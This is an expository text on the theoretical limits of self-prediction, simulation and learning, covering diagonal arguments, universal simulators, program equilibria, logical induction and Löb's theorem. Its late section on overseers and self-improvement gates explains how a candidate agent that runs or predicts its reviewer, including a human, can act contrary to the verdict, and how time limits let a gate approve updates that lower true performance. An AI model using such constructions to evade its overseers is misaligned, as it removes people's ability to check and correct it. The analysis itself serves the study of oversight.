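To infer another device's conclusion, a device therefore needs two set-ups. One guarantees a correct answer to "Will the other conclude yes?", and the other guarantees a correct answer to "Will the other conclude no?" Two devices are distinguishable if every set-up of one can occur together with every set-up of the other. Wolpert's theorem is that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other. The proof is short:

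1. Suppose that Bob and Alice can infer each other. Bob has a set-up for the question whether Alice will conclude yes. Whenever he has it, his answer is the same as hers.
2. Alice has a set-up for the question whether Bob will conclude no. Whenever she has it, her answer is the opposite of his.
3. Since the two are distinguishable, both set-ups occur together in some history. There the answers are the same and also different, which is impossible.

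This is like a game of matching pennies in which both players have to win, which is impossible. More computing power, a halting oracle, or being allowed to answer after the event does not help. But one of the two devices may still infer the other. In a group of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the rest. Two devices can infer each other if their set-ups are linked so that the combination that causes the contradiction never occurs.

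Wolpert also defines strong inference, his counterpart to a universal machine's ability to run another program on any input. The first device must be able to put the second into any set-up and correctly answer either question about the result. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, each would also infer itself, because strong inference is transitive. But no device can infer itself, because it cannot correctly answer whether its own answer will be no.

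The theorem is much weaker when accuracy is measured with probabilities. On Wolpert's scale, an accuracy of 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss, averaged over the two questions. Suppose that 94% of the time both devices are asked whether the other will conclude yes, and they give the same answer. The other three combinations of questions occur 2% of the time each, and the devices then give different answers. Each device is always right when asked whether the other will conclude no, and right in 94 of 96 cases when asked whether the other will conclude yes, so its accuracy is 0.98. One device must still be wrong whenever the two are asked different questions, but that happens only 4% of the time.

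The limit applies again if the set-ups are statistically independent. For two devices with two equally likely set-ups each, the product of their accuracies is at most 1/4. Both can reach an accuracy of 1/2, for example by answering one question perfectly and guessing on the other.

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build an experiment that proves a predictor wrong when the predictor must answer by a deadline. The predictor forecasts which of two detectors a photon will reach. Kleene's recursion theorem gives the experiment access to its own description. The experiment runs the predictor on that description, then adjusts the apparatus to send the photon to the other detector. If the predictor is efficient, the experiment needs only polynomially more resources than the predictor.

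An ordinary computer could contradict the forecast in the same way, so the obstacle is not specific to quantum mechanics. Wani and colleagues propose stopping any forecast based on the experiment's description from reaching a control that affects the current run. Engineers may still store the description, audit it or use it to set up later runs. The restriction removes the contradiction by excluding some experiments from the class.

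### How much more time a simulator needs

Every program with a deadline halts, so one way to predict it is to run it to the end. But the diagonal argument applies to a class in which every program halts.

The class of programs that answer yes or no within a constant multiple of n² steps, where n is the length of the input, does not have closure for predicting with a single universal element, however efficient simulation is. If one of these programs could predict them all, the contrary program built from it would also need only a constant multiple of n² steps. The contrary program would then be in the class too, and the predictor would be wrong about it.

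The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows how much additional time is enough to escape a class. In the sharper form that Fred Hennie and Stearns made possible a year later, it compares a budget of T(n) steps with a larger budget T′(n). If T′(n) grows faster than T(n) × log T(n), and a program can keep track of when T′(n) steps have passed, then some problem is solvable within the larger budget but not within the smaller one. The proof constructs a program D:

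1. The input x consists of the text of a program i followed by any amount of padding. D sets a clock to T′(n) steps and runs i on x.
2. If i answers before the clock runs out, D gives the opposite answer. Otherwise D answers no.
3. Suppose that i solves the same problem as D within T(n) steps. Running i takes D at most c × T(n) × log T(n) steps, where c depends on i but not on the padding.
4. With enough padding, this is less than T′(n). D then finishes the run and contradicts i, so i does not solve the same problem.

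The logarithm arises because the universal machine has a fixed number of tapes, while a program it simulates may use many, with a separate reading position on each. If the universal machine simply marked these positions, it might have to travel a long way between marks at every step, and simulating t steps of the program could take about t² steps.

Hennie and Stearns shifted the stored tapes instead, so that the symbols being read stay in one place. They divided the tapes into blocks that double in size with distance and left some free space in each. A block of 2^k cells moves only about once in 2^k steps, so moving blocks of each size adds, on average, a constant number of steps per simulated step. There are about log t block sizes, so simulating t steps takes about t × log t steps.

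Ignoring constants, simulating a million-step program takes about 20 million steps, and a simulator limited to a million steps can run any program of up to about 60,000 steps. A class with a fixed step limit can therefore contain a member that simulates every program with a somewhat smaller limit, at least on long inputs, and a program with a somewhat larger limit can simulate the whole class. Simulation adds less overhead in memory than in time. A universal machine needs only a constant multiple of the original program's memory, and the corresponding theorem for memory has no logarithmic factor.

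### Circuits that imitate circuits

A circuit is a fixed network of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits, such as "and". It has no loops, so its running time is fixed in advance. A universal circuit takes a description of another circuit as part of its input and computes what that circuit would compute.

In 1976 Leslie Valiant constructed universal circuits of size about s × log s that can simulate any circuit with up to s gates. They consist of programmable gates joined by a network of switches, which can connect any gate's output to any later gate. Valiant built this network from two networks of half the size, each of those from two smaller ones, and so on. Each round of halving adds switches in proportion to s, and there are about log s rounds.

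No universal circuit can be much smaller, because it has to read the description of the circuit it simulates. Each gate can take its inputs from about s places, so recording the wiring takes about log s bits per gate. For 1,000 gates, that is about 10,000 bits, even after removing the information about gate order, which doesn't matter. A circuit with 1,000 two-input gates can read at most 2,000 bits, so it can't read the full description of a circuit its own size. A more compact code would not help for large s, because the number of different functions that such circuits compute grows in much the same way as the number of descriptions.

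No circuit of s gates can run every circuit of that size from its description, because some of those descriptions are too long for it to read. This failure doesn't depend on a contrary member, one that does the opposite of whatever is predicted of it. The objection that an agent can't fit inside its own head was wrong about the text of a program, but a similar limit does apply to circuits of a fixed size.

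### Transformers that simulate transformers

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, also pass their input through a fixed number of layers. They represent a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). In each layer, one or more attention heads replace every vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from the sequence. The weights depend on how well the vectors match.

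Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, constructed a transformer that simulates any single attention layer up to a given size. Its input contains the tokens X and two matrices A and V that describe the layer. It computes

softmax(XAXᵀ)XV,

where softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1. The construction does this with separate components for transposing a matrix, multiplying two matrices and applying softmax, so it needs no training.

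As with universal circuits, the simulator is larger than what it simulates. Its number of layers stays fixed, but its number of heads grows with the length of the text. Multiplying out the table of scores for 100 tokens takes about 10,000 heads, while the original layer may have only one. A larger simulator can do everything a smaller one can, but no single simulator handles texts of every length.

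*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) describes a simulator with the same number of layers and heads as its target but greater width, meaning longer vectors. Both transformers have only attention layers. The simulator's internal weights never change, and the target's weights go into the embedding, the matrix that turns the input into vectors.

Suppose the target has four layers, vectors of length 512, and heads that work with vectors of length 64. The simulator needs vectors of length 2,560 if the target has one head per layer, and about 2.7 million if it has eight. The length grows this much because information can pass through any of the eight heads in each layer, which makes 8⁴ = 4,096 routes, and the simulator stores separate numbers for each route.

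Liu and colleagues prove that the width of any simulator that reproduces the target's attention weights must grow exponentially. With H heads in each of L layers, where H is at least 2, the width must be at least about H^(L/2), even if the target's own vectors have length 1.

At the required width, a transformer with random internal weights is universal with probability 1. Liu and colleagues trained only the embeddings of such transformers, and of their hand-built ones, to balance parentheses and follow chains of references, and got perfect or nearly perfect results. But preparing an embedding that contains another model's weights, or training an embedding, happens outside the simulator.

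A network can also simulate another by taking more time. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) describes a fixed transformer that emulates other neural networks when their weights, which must come from a restricted set, are in its prompt. The prompt's length grows with the complexity of the weight matrices, and the transformer generates at least one token for every layer and every item of data.

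### Stopping at random

Two programs with equal budgets can't fully simulate each other, but they can stop the simulation early. A limit of ten levels would need a counter, and the copy at the last level would behave differently from the original. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) instead has each program stop simulating at random, so every copy is the same program.

In Oesterheld's setting, players submit programs that can read each other's code. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates at once with a small probability e, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, each starts a chain of simulations that ends when one program cooperates at once. Every earlier program in the chain copies that result, so both players cooperate. A chain has 1/e programs on average, or 20 if e is 0.05, and fewer than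 1% of chains then have more than 100.

In the earlier example of grim triggers, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 5. With these payoffs, an opponent that always defects against Oesterheld's program gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2. An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, and no mixture of the two does better, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. Programs can also cooperate by proving theorems about each other, without running anything. Meulemans and colleagues point out that much of the work on cooperation between similar agents assumes that they can read each other's code, which a learner can't do.

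Random stopping also works in matching pennies, where no deterministic forecast could be right. Suppose that each program plays heads at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the other. After running the other, the first program plays the same move it saw, and the second plays the opposite. If they play heads with probabilities h and k, then h = 0.05 + 0.95k and k = 0.05 + 0.95(1 − h), which gives h ≈ 0.526 and k ≈ 0.501. As the probability of stopping at once shrinks toward 0, both h and k approach 1/2, their value in the Nash equilibrium, and neither program needs an oracle.

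However, each program obtains only one sample of the other's behaviour, not the probabilities. A better estimate takes several runs, and in a game with three players each program must run both others. In either case, the chain of simulations becomes a tree. If programs make two calls whenever they simulate, each program starts 2(1 − e) others on average. The tree is certain to end only if this number is at most 1, so e must be at least 1/2.

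When e is below 1/2, the probability q that the tree ends is the smaller solution of q = e + (1 − e)q², which is e/(1 − e). For e = 0.05 this is about 5%, so the programs run forever about 95% of the time. At e = 0.6, the average tree has only five programs, but 60% of programs stop without simulating their opponents.

### Reflective oracles for short programs

A program that queries a reflective oracle doesn't have to run its opponent. The full oracle is not computable, but a limited version is. The limited version has to answer correctly only about programs that use the same oracle and halt within C steps, where C is a fixed bound. A program can't write a query of more than C symbols in C steps, so only finitely many queries matter. The answers to those queries come from an equilibrium of a finite game, like the one Fallenstein and colleagues constructed.

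The bound has to stay the same along a chain of queries. A more generous rule might give each program a number n and cover every program whose running time is polynomial in n. But let A be any program that eventually halts with a yes or no, and let E be the following program:

1. Run A for n steps. If A halts, give its answer.
2. Otherwise ask the oracle what E would answer with 2n in place of n, and repeat that answer.

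Each copy of E stays within its own time limit, so the oracle has to be right about all of them. But the limit doubles with each query, so a chain that starts with 1,000 steps reaches a trillion after 30 queries and eventually exceeds A's running time. The oracle's first answer would then reveal what A outputs, however long A runs. By the diagonal argument, no computable oracle could do this for every such A. If no query may have a larger limit than the program that makes it, E cannot give itself more time.

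Even with a fixed bound, programs can share a long calculation. One program carries out a few steps, then queries the oracle about another program that continues from the current contents of memory. A calculation with 100 bits of memory could take up to 2^100 steps, although no single program runs for long. The fixed bound therefore limits the memory of a shared calculation much more than its total time.

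Programs in the class can predict one another with short queries to the oracle, but computing the oracle's answers may take far more time than any of the programs has. There are about two million possible queries of up to 20 bits. If each program may call the oracle once, the construction by Fallenstein and colleagues turns these queries into a game with about six million players, and computing the answers means finding an equilibrium of that game.

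## Learning when the truth is outside the hypothesis class

A real learner cannot rely on a reflective oracle, so when it observes other learners as powerful as itself, its hypotheses will usually not include an exact model of them. This violates realizability, the assumption that the truth is in the hypothesis class, so the learner's forecasts are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth.

### The nearest wrong hypothesis

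The learner from earlier considers only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 1/4 and one that lands heads with probability 3/4. Suppose it observes a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 3/4 coin, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 flips with 60 heads, the odds are 3^20 to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. From then on, the learner assigns heads a probability very close to 0.75.

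The learner has settled on the hypothesis nearest the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss per observation compared with a forecaster who knows the truth. This extra loss is 0.08 bits per flip for the 3/4 coin and 0.40 for the 1/4 coin. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in well-behaved cases with independent observations, the learner's probability concentrates on the nearest hypotheses. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, gave conditions under which this also happens in much larger classes.

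If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the learner may never settle on one, as an example by Berk showed. This happens with the two coins when the real coin is fair. The odds between them are then 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. A lead of ten is ordinary after 100 flips, and it gives odds of 59,049 to 1 in favor of one wrong coin. Later the lead changes sides, and the learner becomes just as sure of the other wrong coin.

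More data can make up for a bad prior but generally not for a bad class, as Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. A bad class also makes the learner's stated uncertainty unreliable. With the 0.6 coin, the learner is almost certain of a wrong hypothesis and loses 1.05 bits per flip, more than the 1 bit it would lose by always predicting 1/2.

Unlike a coin, an opponent can react to the forecasts. Suppose Ann plays matching pennies with the two coins as her hypotheses about Bob, and Bob can compute her forecasts. At even odds she plays heads, so Bob plays tails. Her probability of heads then falls to 3/8, so she plays tails and Bob plays heads, which brings her back to even odds. Ann loses every round because Bob alternates and neither of her hypotheses can represent alternation.

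### When updating makes things worse

Sometimes a Bayesian learner does not even find the nearest hypothesis. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) generated each point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, they drew x at random between −1 and 1 and set y to noise around 0. On tails, they set both x and y to 0. The learner's hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x.

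The flat line y = 0 is the best hypothesis in this class, and it had a substantial prior weight. Half the points lie exactly on it. Yet the learner fitted a wiggly curve to 100 such points and predicted badly. In further experiments with more general linear models, the learner moved its probability to more and more complex hypotheses as the data grew.

The flat line's noise level is too high at x = 0 and too low elsewhere. A mixture of complicated curves can do better on log loss if the curves are close together near x = 0 and spread out elsewhere, because its predictive distribution is then narrow only where the data have no noise. So the mixture has lower log loss than any individual hypothesis, which dominance allows, even though its average curve predicts y poorly. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard updating is fine for someone who cares only about log loss.

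Their repair is to update more slowly. They raise the probability that each hypothesis gives to the data to a power between 0 and 1, called the learning rate. With a rate of 1/2, the odds of 3.5 billion to 1 for the two coins would fall to 59,049 to 1. Their method chooses the rate from the data and picked about 0.4 in the polynomial example, where it performed very well. They leave open how often real data cause this kind of failure. Updating more slowly also adds no new hypotheses, so it would not help Ann against Bob.

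### Models that leave part of the process open

A hypothesis does not have to say everything. Consider a sequence of bits such as

11 00 00 11 00 …

in which every even bit copies the one before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. The odd bits might come from an opponent far more complex than the learner. A learner that knows only the copying rule can still predict half the sequence perfectly.

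*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) represents such a rule as a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution in which the even bits are copies. Another incomplete model might contain every distribution in which the next number is odd, or every distribution that always gives each of three symbols a probability of at least 0.1.

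Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts come to satisfy, with probability 1, every model on the list that the true process satisfies. This holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing everything the models leave open.

Kosoy's forecaster works like a betting market. If it kept giving the copied bit a probability of 0.8, a gambler could pay 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the copy occurs, and gain 20 cents each time. The forecaster sets its prices so that all the gamblers together make no net profit, which limits what any one of them can win. So the ticket's price has to approach a dollar. A fixed-point theorem similar to the one behind reflective oracles guarantees that suitable prices exist.

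The theorem gives no rate of convergence. It also guarantees less than Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because the forecasts become reliable only over a horizon chosen in advance, not over the whole future. The forecaster is still harder to compute than its models, as Kosoy acknowledges for forecasters in general, but this matters less than it did for AIXI because a simple rule can be true of an opponent as complex as the forecaster.

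### Acting on the worst case

A set of distributions does not determine a single expected payoff, so an agent needs a further rule for choosing actions. In infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to develop in 2020, the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected payoff, meaning the lowest expected payoff the policy has under any distribution in the set. If the agent has several sets as hypotheses, it averages a policy's worst-case payoffs across them, weighted by their prior probabilities.

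Suppose an agent plays matching pennies for a dollar a round, and its only hypothesis is that the opponent may do anything. If its moves are predictable, it could lose a dollar every round. If it instead chooses each move by tossing a fair coin, and the opponent can't see the toss in advance, it is guaranteed to break even on average. This works even against an opponent as capable as the agent or more so, and the agent doesn't need a model of that opponent.

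An agent can do better if it learns part of the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the opponent repeats its own last move in every even round and is unpredictable in odd rounds. An agent that learns this rule tosses a coin in odd rounds, wins every even round, and earns an average of 50 cents per round.

The drawback of pessimism is clearest when the other player is friendly. Suppose two players can each join a project or stay out. A player who joins gets a reward of 3 if the other joins too and 0 otherwise, and a player who stays out always gets 1. If the agent's best hypothesis guarantees only that the other player joins at least 30% of the time, the worst-case expected reward for joining is 0.9. This is less than the 1 it gets by staying out, so the agent stays out. But the other player might join 90% of the time, which would make the expected reward for joining 2.7.

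A Bayesian who tracked frequencies would join, but she would be easy to exploit, for example by a player who joins until she does and then stops. Worst-case reasoning seems better in games of pure conflict, where the opponent is trying to minimize the agent's payoff. In other games, its value depends on whether the agent's hypotheses are narrow enough to rule out most of the bad cases.

### What universal predictors make of copied bits

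Solomonoff's M can fail to learn the copying rule, even though it learns every computable sequence. Its guarantee covers only sequences from a computable source, and the odd bits need not have one. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that on some sequence of this kind, M's forecast for the copied bit never converges to 1.

The trouble comes from programs that print a few bits and then get stuck. The proof first finds strings after which nearly all the remaining programs are stuck:

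1. Choose a number n and start with the empty string z. Run the approximation of M from below. Whenever the lower bound on M(z0) or M(z1) passes 2^−n, add the other bit to z.
2. Each addition leaves behind a probability of more than 2^−n, so there are fewer than 2^n additions. Afterwards M(z0) and M(z1) are both at most 2^−n.
3. A program that knows n can carry out this procedure and print z. Describing n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, so M(z) is at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor.

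For n = 30, the two continuations have a combined probability of at most two in a billion, while z has a probability of about 1/900, ignoring the constant. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into one infinite sequence and then write every bit twice. Any program that gets stuck after a bit of the original sequence has a counterpart that gets stuck between that bit and its copy, so M keeps assigning substantial probability to the sequence ending just before a copy.

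This failure is fairly mild, because the missing probability is on neither bit, and anyone who always bet on the likelier bit would eventually be right about every copy. Rescaling the two forecasts so that they add up to 1 solves the problem. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled predictor learns every computable rule for selected bits, although their proof relied on an unpublished result.

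*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) bounds the rescaled predictor's errors. If a program of k bits describes the rule, the squared errors on the bits the rule determines have a finite sum, but the bound on that sum grows exponentially with k. For k = 20, it includes a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. It is unknown whether a much smaller bound holds. For some rules, the unsquared errors have an infinite sum.

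### How closure helps with partial rules

The predictor that uses a reflective oracle does much better because of closure. Kusum compares it with a second predictor that gives each copied bit a probability of 1 and otherwise repeats the first predictor's forecasts. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the second predictor is also in the class, and the first dominates it.

Suppose the second predictor has a weight of 2^−20. By dominance, the first loses at most 20 bits more than the second on any sequence. On a sequence that obeys the copying rule, both have the same loss on the odd bits, and the second loses nothing on the even bits. The first therefore loses at most 20 bits in total on the even bits, so it can give a copy a probability of 1/2 or less at most 20 times, however the odd bits are chosen.

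This argument does not work for M. A predictor that uses M's forecasts may fall outside the class that M dominates, because those forecasts are harder to compute than the members of the class.

Kusum's general theorem covers rules that give a permitted range for the probability of the next bit after each history. The range might be from 0.4 to 0.6, or from 0 to 1 where the rule leaves the bit open. If a forecast falls outside the range, the comparison predictor moves it to the nearest end, so a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.6 when the range is 0.4 to 0.6.

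The theorem shows that if the true process always stays within the permitted ranges, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecasts and the ranges is at most a constant plus about 0.35 for each bit needed to describe the ranges. For a 20-bit description, the bound is about 7 plus the constant. The forecasts therefore approach the permitted ranges with probability 1, even if no program could generate the process.

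The general theorem and the result on copied bits both need the oracle, but the rescaled M does not. Kosoy's theorem allows many more kinds of incomplete model, but it applies to a forecaster built for the purpose and gives no bound on the forecaster's errors. Kusum's theorem applies to the standard reflective predictor. It also covers rules that give probabilities instead of definite bits, which answers, for that predictor, a question Lattimore and colleagues left open.

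### A reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit

A program may have its opponent's code but too little time to run it. The opponent's action follows logically from that code, and ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about what follows logically from known facts. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement implies this, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as certain of the digit as of the sum.

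*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) allows such doubts by treating probabilities as prices. Each day the reasoner sets prices for sentences in a formal language, and a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, another program slowly proves theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that computes each day's trades in polynomial time can exploit it.

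A computable logical inductor exists. Its construction pools the trades of all efficient traders, with limits on their budgets, and each day searches for prices at which the pool can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must respond continuously to prices, so the pool cannot switch from buying to selling without passing through a price at which it does neither.

Such a reasoner learns any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from. Suppose a fast program prints a list of other programs, all of which halt, though some run for an enormous time. The inductor's price on day n for "the n-th program halts" approaches a dollar as n grows, long before anyone could finish running the program. If none of the programs halts, the inductor learns not to expect them to halt within any given computable time limit. The diagonal argument still rules out a perfect halting test, but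 the inductor can learn a great deal about a peer's code without one.

The inductor also learns about its own prices. If a fast program can write down a series of sentences, one for each day, then the inductor learns to price statements of the form "on day n, the price of the n-th sentence is between 60 and 70 cents". It eventually prices the true statements near a dollar and the false ones near zero, except when the n-th sentence's price is extremely close to 60 or 70 cents.

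Those exceptions let it avoid the liar paradox. Suppose a sentence for day n states that its own price on that day will be below 80 cents. Traders would buy if the price were clearly lower, because the sentence would be true, and sell if it were clearly higher, because the sentence would be false. *Logical Induction* proves that the price converges to 80 cents, ending up so close that efficient traders cannot tell which side it is on. To them, the sentence looks 80% likely to be true.

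A reflective oracle answers the liar program with a genuinely random bit, but the inductor's price is a definite number, so anyone with enough time can compute it and find out whether the sentence is true. The inductor's trust in its own later prices has a similar limit. It defers to them if it knows them approximately, but an exact report of tomorrow's price for a sentence about that price would settle whether the sentence is true.

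The inductor takes longer than polynomial time, so it lies outside the class of traders that cannot exploit it. A reader commenting on MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* raised this as an objection to ideal theories, arguing that the ideal rule is too slow to belong to the class of practical strategies because it searches the whole class, while an agent can only run strategies within it. Another reader replied that full search is also impossible in chess, yet searching a few moves ahead still makes a decent chess program. The chess example shows that an unreachable ideal can suggest good methods, but the first reader is right that the ideal rule lies outside the class it searches.

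*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists further drawbacks. The paper's algorithm wastes resources, does not make decisions, and has poor bounds on how quickly it learns. The logical induction criterion concerns only the long run, so it alone guarantees nothing about an inductor's forecasts on any particular day. For example, an inductor would still be a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 were replaced with zero.

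## Checking an equally capable system without simulating it

An overseer is a system that predicts, checks or judges another system's behaviour. Predicting an equally capable system is hard partly because the prediction has to be made before the system acts. But an overseer often has the easier task of deciding whether an output that is already fixed is right.

Suppose a program reports that 8,051 = 83 × 97. The overseer can confirm this with one multiplication, without knowing how the program found the factors, though finding them may have taken far longer. The program has already given its answer, so it can't change it in response to the verdict. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't apply, because it requires a program whose behaviour can still depend on the verdict.

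If the output is itself a program, however, its text is fixed, but an overseer deciding whether to approve it must still predict its behaviour. That behaviour might depend on the verdict, which the program could compute by running a copy of the overseer or infer later from having been put into use.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property concerns what programs compute if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. It is nontrivial if some programs have it and others don't. One such property is outputting 1 when given 0.

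The proof uses the diagonal argument again. Suppose a program V could always decide whether a program has the property. Then another program, D, could run V on D's own text and behave like a program that lacks the property if V outputs yes, or like one that has it if V outputs no, so V would be wrong about D.

The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 characters, or of its running time, such as halting within a million steps. An overseer can decide both. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, since it rules out only a single procedure that is right about every program. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that reads a whole number and prints its double always prints an even number. Engineers routinely prove much harder facts.

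A checker that may answer "unknown" can therefore be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The checker will be useful if programmers supply the proofs themselves or write their programs so that the proofs are easy to find.

### Gates that approve updates to an agent

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that proposes changes to itself. An automated gate, such as a test suite or another model acting as reviewer, accepts or rejects each change. The gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement.

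In the simplest case Moser and colleagues consider, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given 0, and otherwise scores 0. The current agent scores 0. One candidate runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. This candidate is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so no gate that always answers is both sound and complete. They acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem.

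Their second theorem shows that the gate can fail even when it only has to find one improvement, if a proposal generator offers any, and can read the generator's code. The generator they construct offers one new candidate, followed by endless copies of the current agent. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if the gate doesn't. If the gate picks the candidate, it has picked a program that is no better than the current agent, and if it doesn't, it has missed the only improvement.

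Randomizing the gate doesn't help if it must halt on every sequence of coin flips and err at most a third of the time. A deterministic program could run the gate on every sequence and return the more probable verdict, which would make it a gate of the kind already ruled out. Hiding the gate's code may stop a proposer from constructing the troublesome candidate, but the candidate still exists.

The result assumes that the gate must be right about every candidate, that candidates can run the gate, and that the score counts behaviour after any length of time. If the gate doesn't have to recognise every improvement, it can be designed to accept only updates that come with a proof of improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works this way. Such a gate is sound if its axioms are sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

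With a time limit, the gate can be both sound and complete, though only for the score within that limit. Suppose the generator offers at most 100 candidates, and each has a million steps to produce its output. The gate can run them all. A candidate that tries to run the gate first will exceed its limit, because the gate's work takes more than a million steps. But running 100 candidates may take the gate 100 million steps, so this guarantee requires an overseer with more time than the systems it checks.

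A time limit also allows a failure that involves no self-reference. Suppose an agent solves all ten tasks in a benchmark but takes slightly longer than the limit on each. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update brings one task under the limit but makes the agent stop solving another slow one, so after five updates both scores are 5. The gate correctly accepted each update by the measured score, even though the true score fell each time. Occasionally testing with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

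Moser and colleagues note that their theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure. Even so, a candidate that can predict the person's decision, or tell that it has been approved, can do the opposite of what the person expected.

### Löb's theorem and trust between equals

An overseer could avoid running or testing another system if it could trust that system's proofs. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove and wants to hand a task to a second agent with the same axioms. It can't check each of the second agent's proofs without doing much of the work itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that the first agent has to affirm in advance every judgement the second might make. For every statement P, it has to prove that if the second agent proves P, then P is true.

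Löb's theorem shows why this is impossible. Take any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves "if P is provable, then P", it also proves P. The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that programs can obtain their own text.
2. If S is provable, the system can also prove that it is, by checking the proof. Combining this with S gives a proof of P. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then P is provable".
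3. By assumption, the system proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S. So it proves S.
4. Since S now has a proof, the system proves that S is provable, and with step 3 it proves P.

Now let P be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that all its own conclusions are true, or that all the conclusions of another system with the same axioms are. It can prove that a conclusion is true if provable only when it can already prove that conclusion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle for AI agents in 2013. The obstacle doesn't prevent an agent from reading a finished proof and accepting its conclusion.

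An agent can trust a second agent if it has an extra axiom stating that everything the second agent proves is true. But it can't trust an equal that also has this axiom, so in a chain of such agents, each agent has one fewer axiom than the one before it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power.

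The obstacle extends beyond arithmetic to logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard versions of these logics become inconsistent when they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this to sketch conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility never prefers to rewrite its later self. In the simplest version, the agent chooses its entire policy at the start. This leaves its later self nothing to work out, so the agent hardly needs to trust it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had wanted an agent to be able to trust another even when it can't predict what the other will do.

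In the more realistic version, the agent decides one situation at a time, and the theorem assumes that it coordinates well with itself. Suppose the agent chooses red or green, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and a mixture earns nothing. If the agent thinks its other self is 80% likely to choose red, it expects $4 from red and only $2 from green. It therefore chooses red both times, though it would have done better to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues concede that their result depends too heavily on the assumption, which excludes such cases.

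### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem also lets some programs rely on each other to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's code before playing one round. One of them, FairBot, looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

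Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, and they avoid the circular waiting that occurs when two programs simulate each other. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. By the definition of FairBot, if P is provable, then P is true. This implication is itself provable from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and both copies find the proof and cooperate.

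FairBot needs to prove only one statement, that its opponent cooperates, rather than trust all of its opponent's conclusions. When the opponent is a copy of FairBot, finding a proof of that statement makes it true. The theorem can also lead to defection. By the same argument, a program that defects when it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against itself.

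An older program, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots written in different programming languages defect against each other. FairBot can cooperate with other versions of itself, even some that use different axioms. But it also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although defecting against them would earn more. PrudentBot corrects this by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects.

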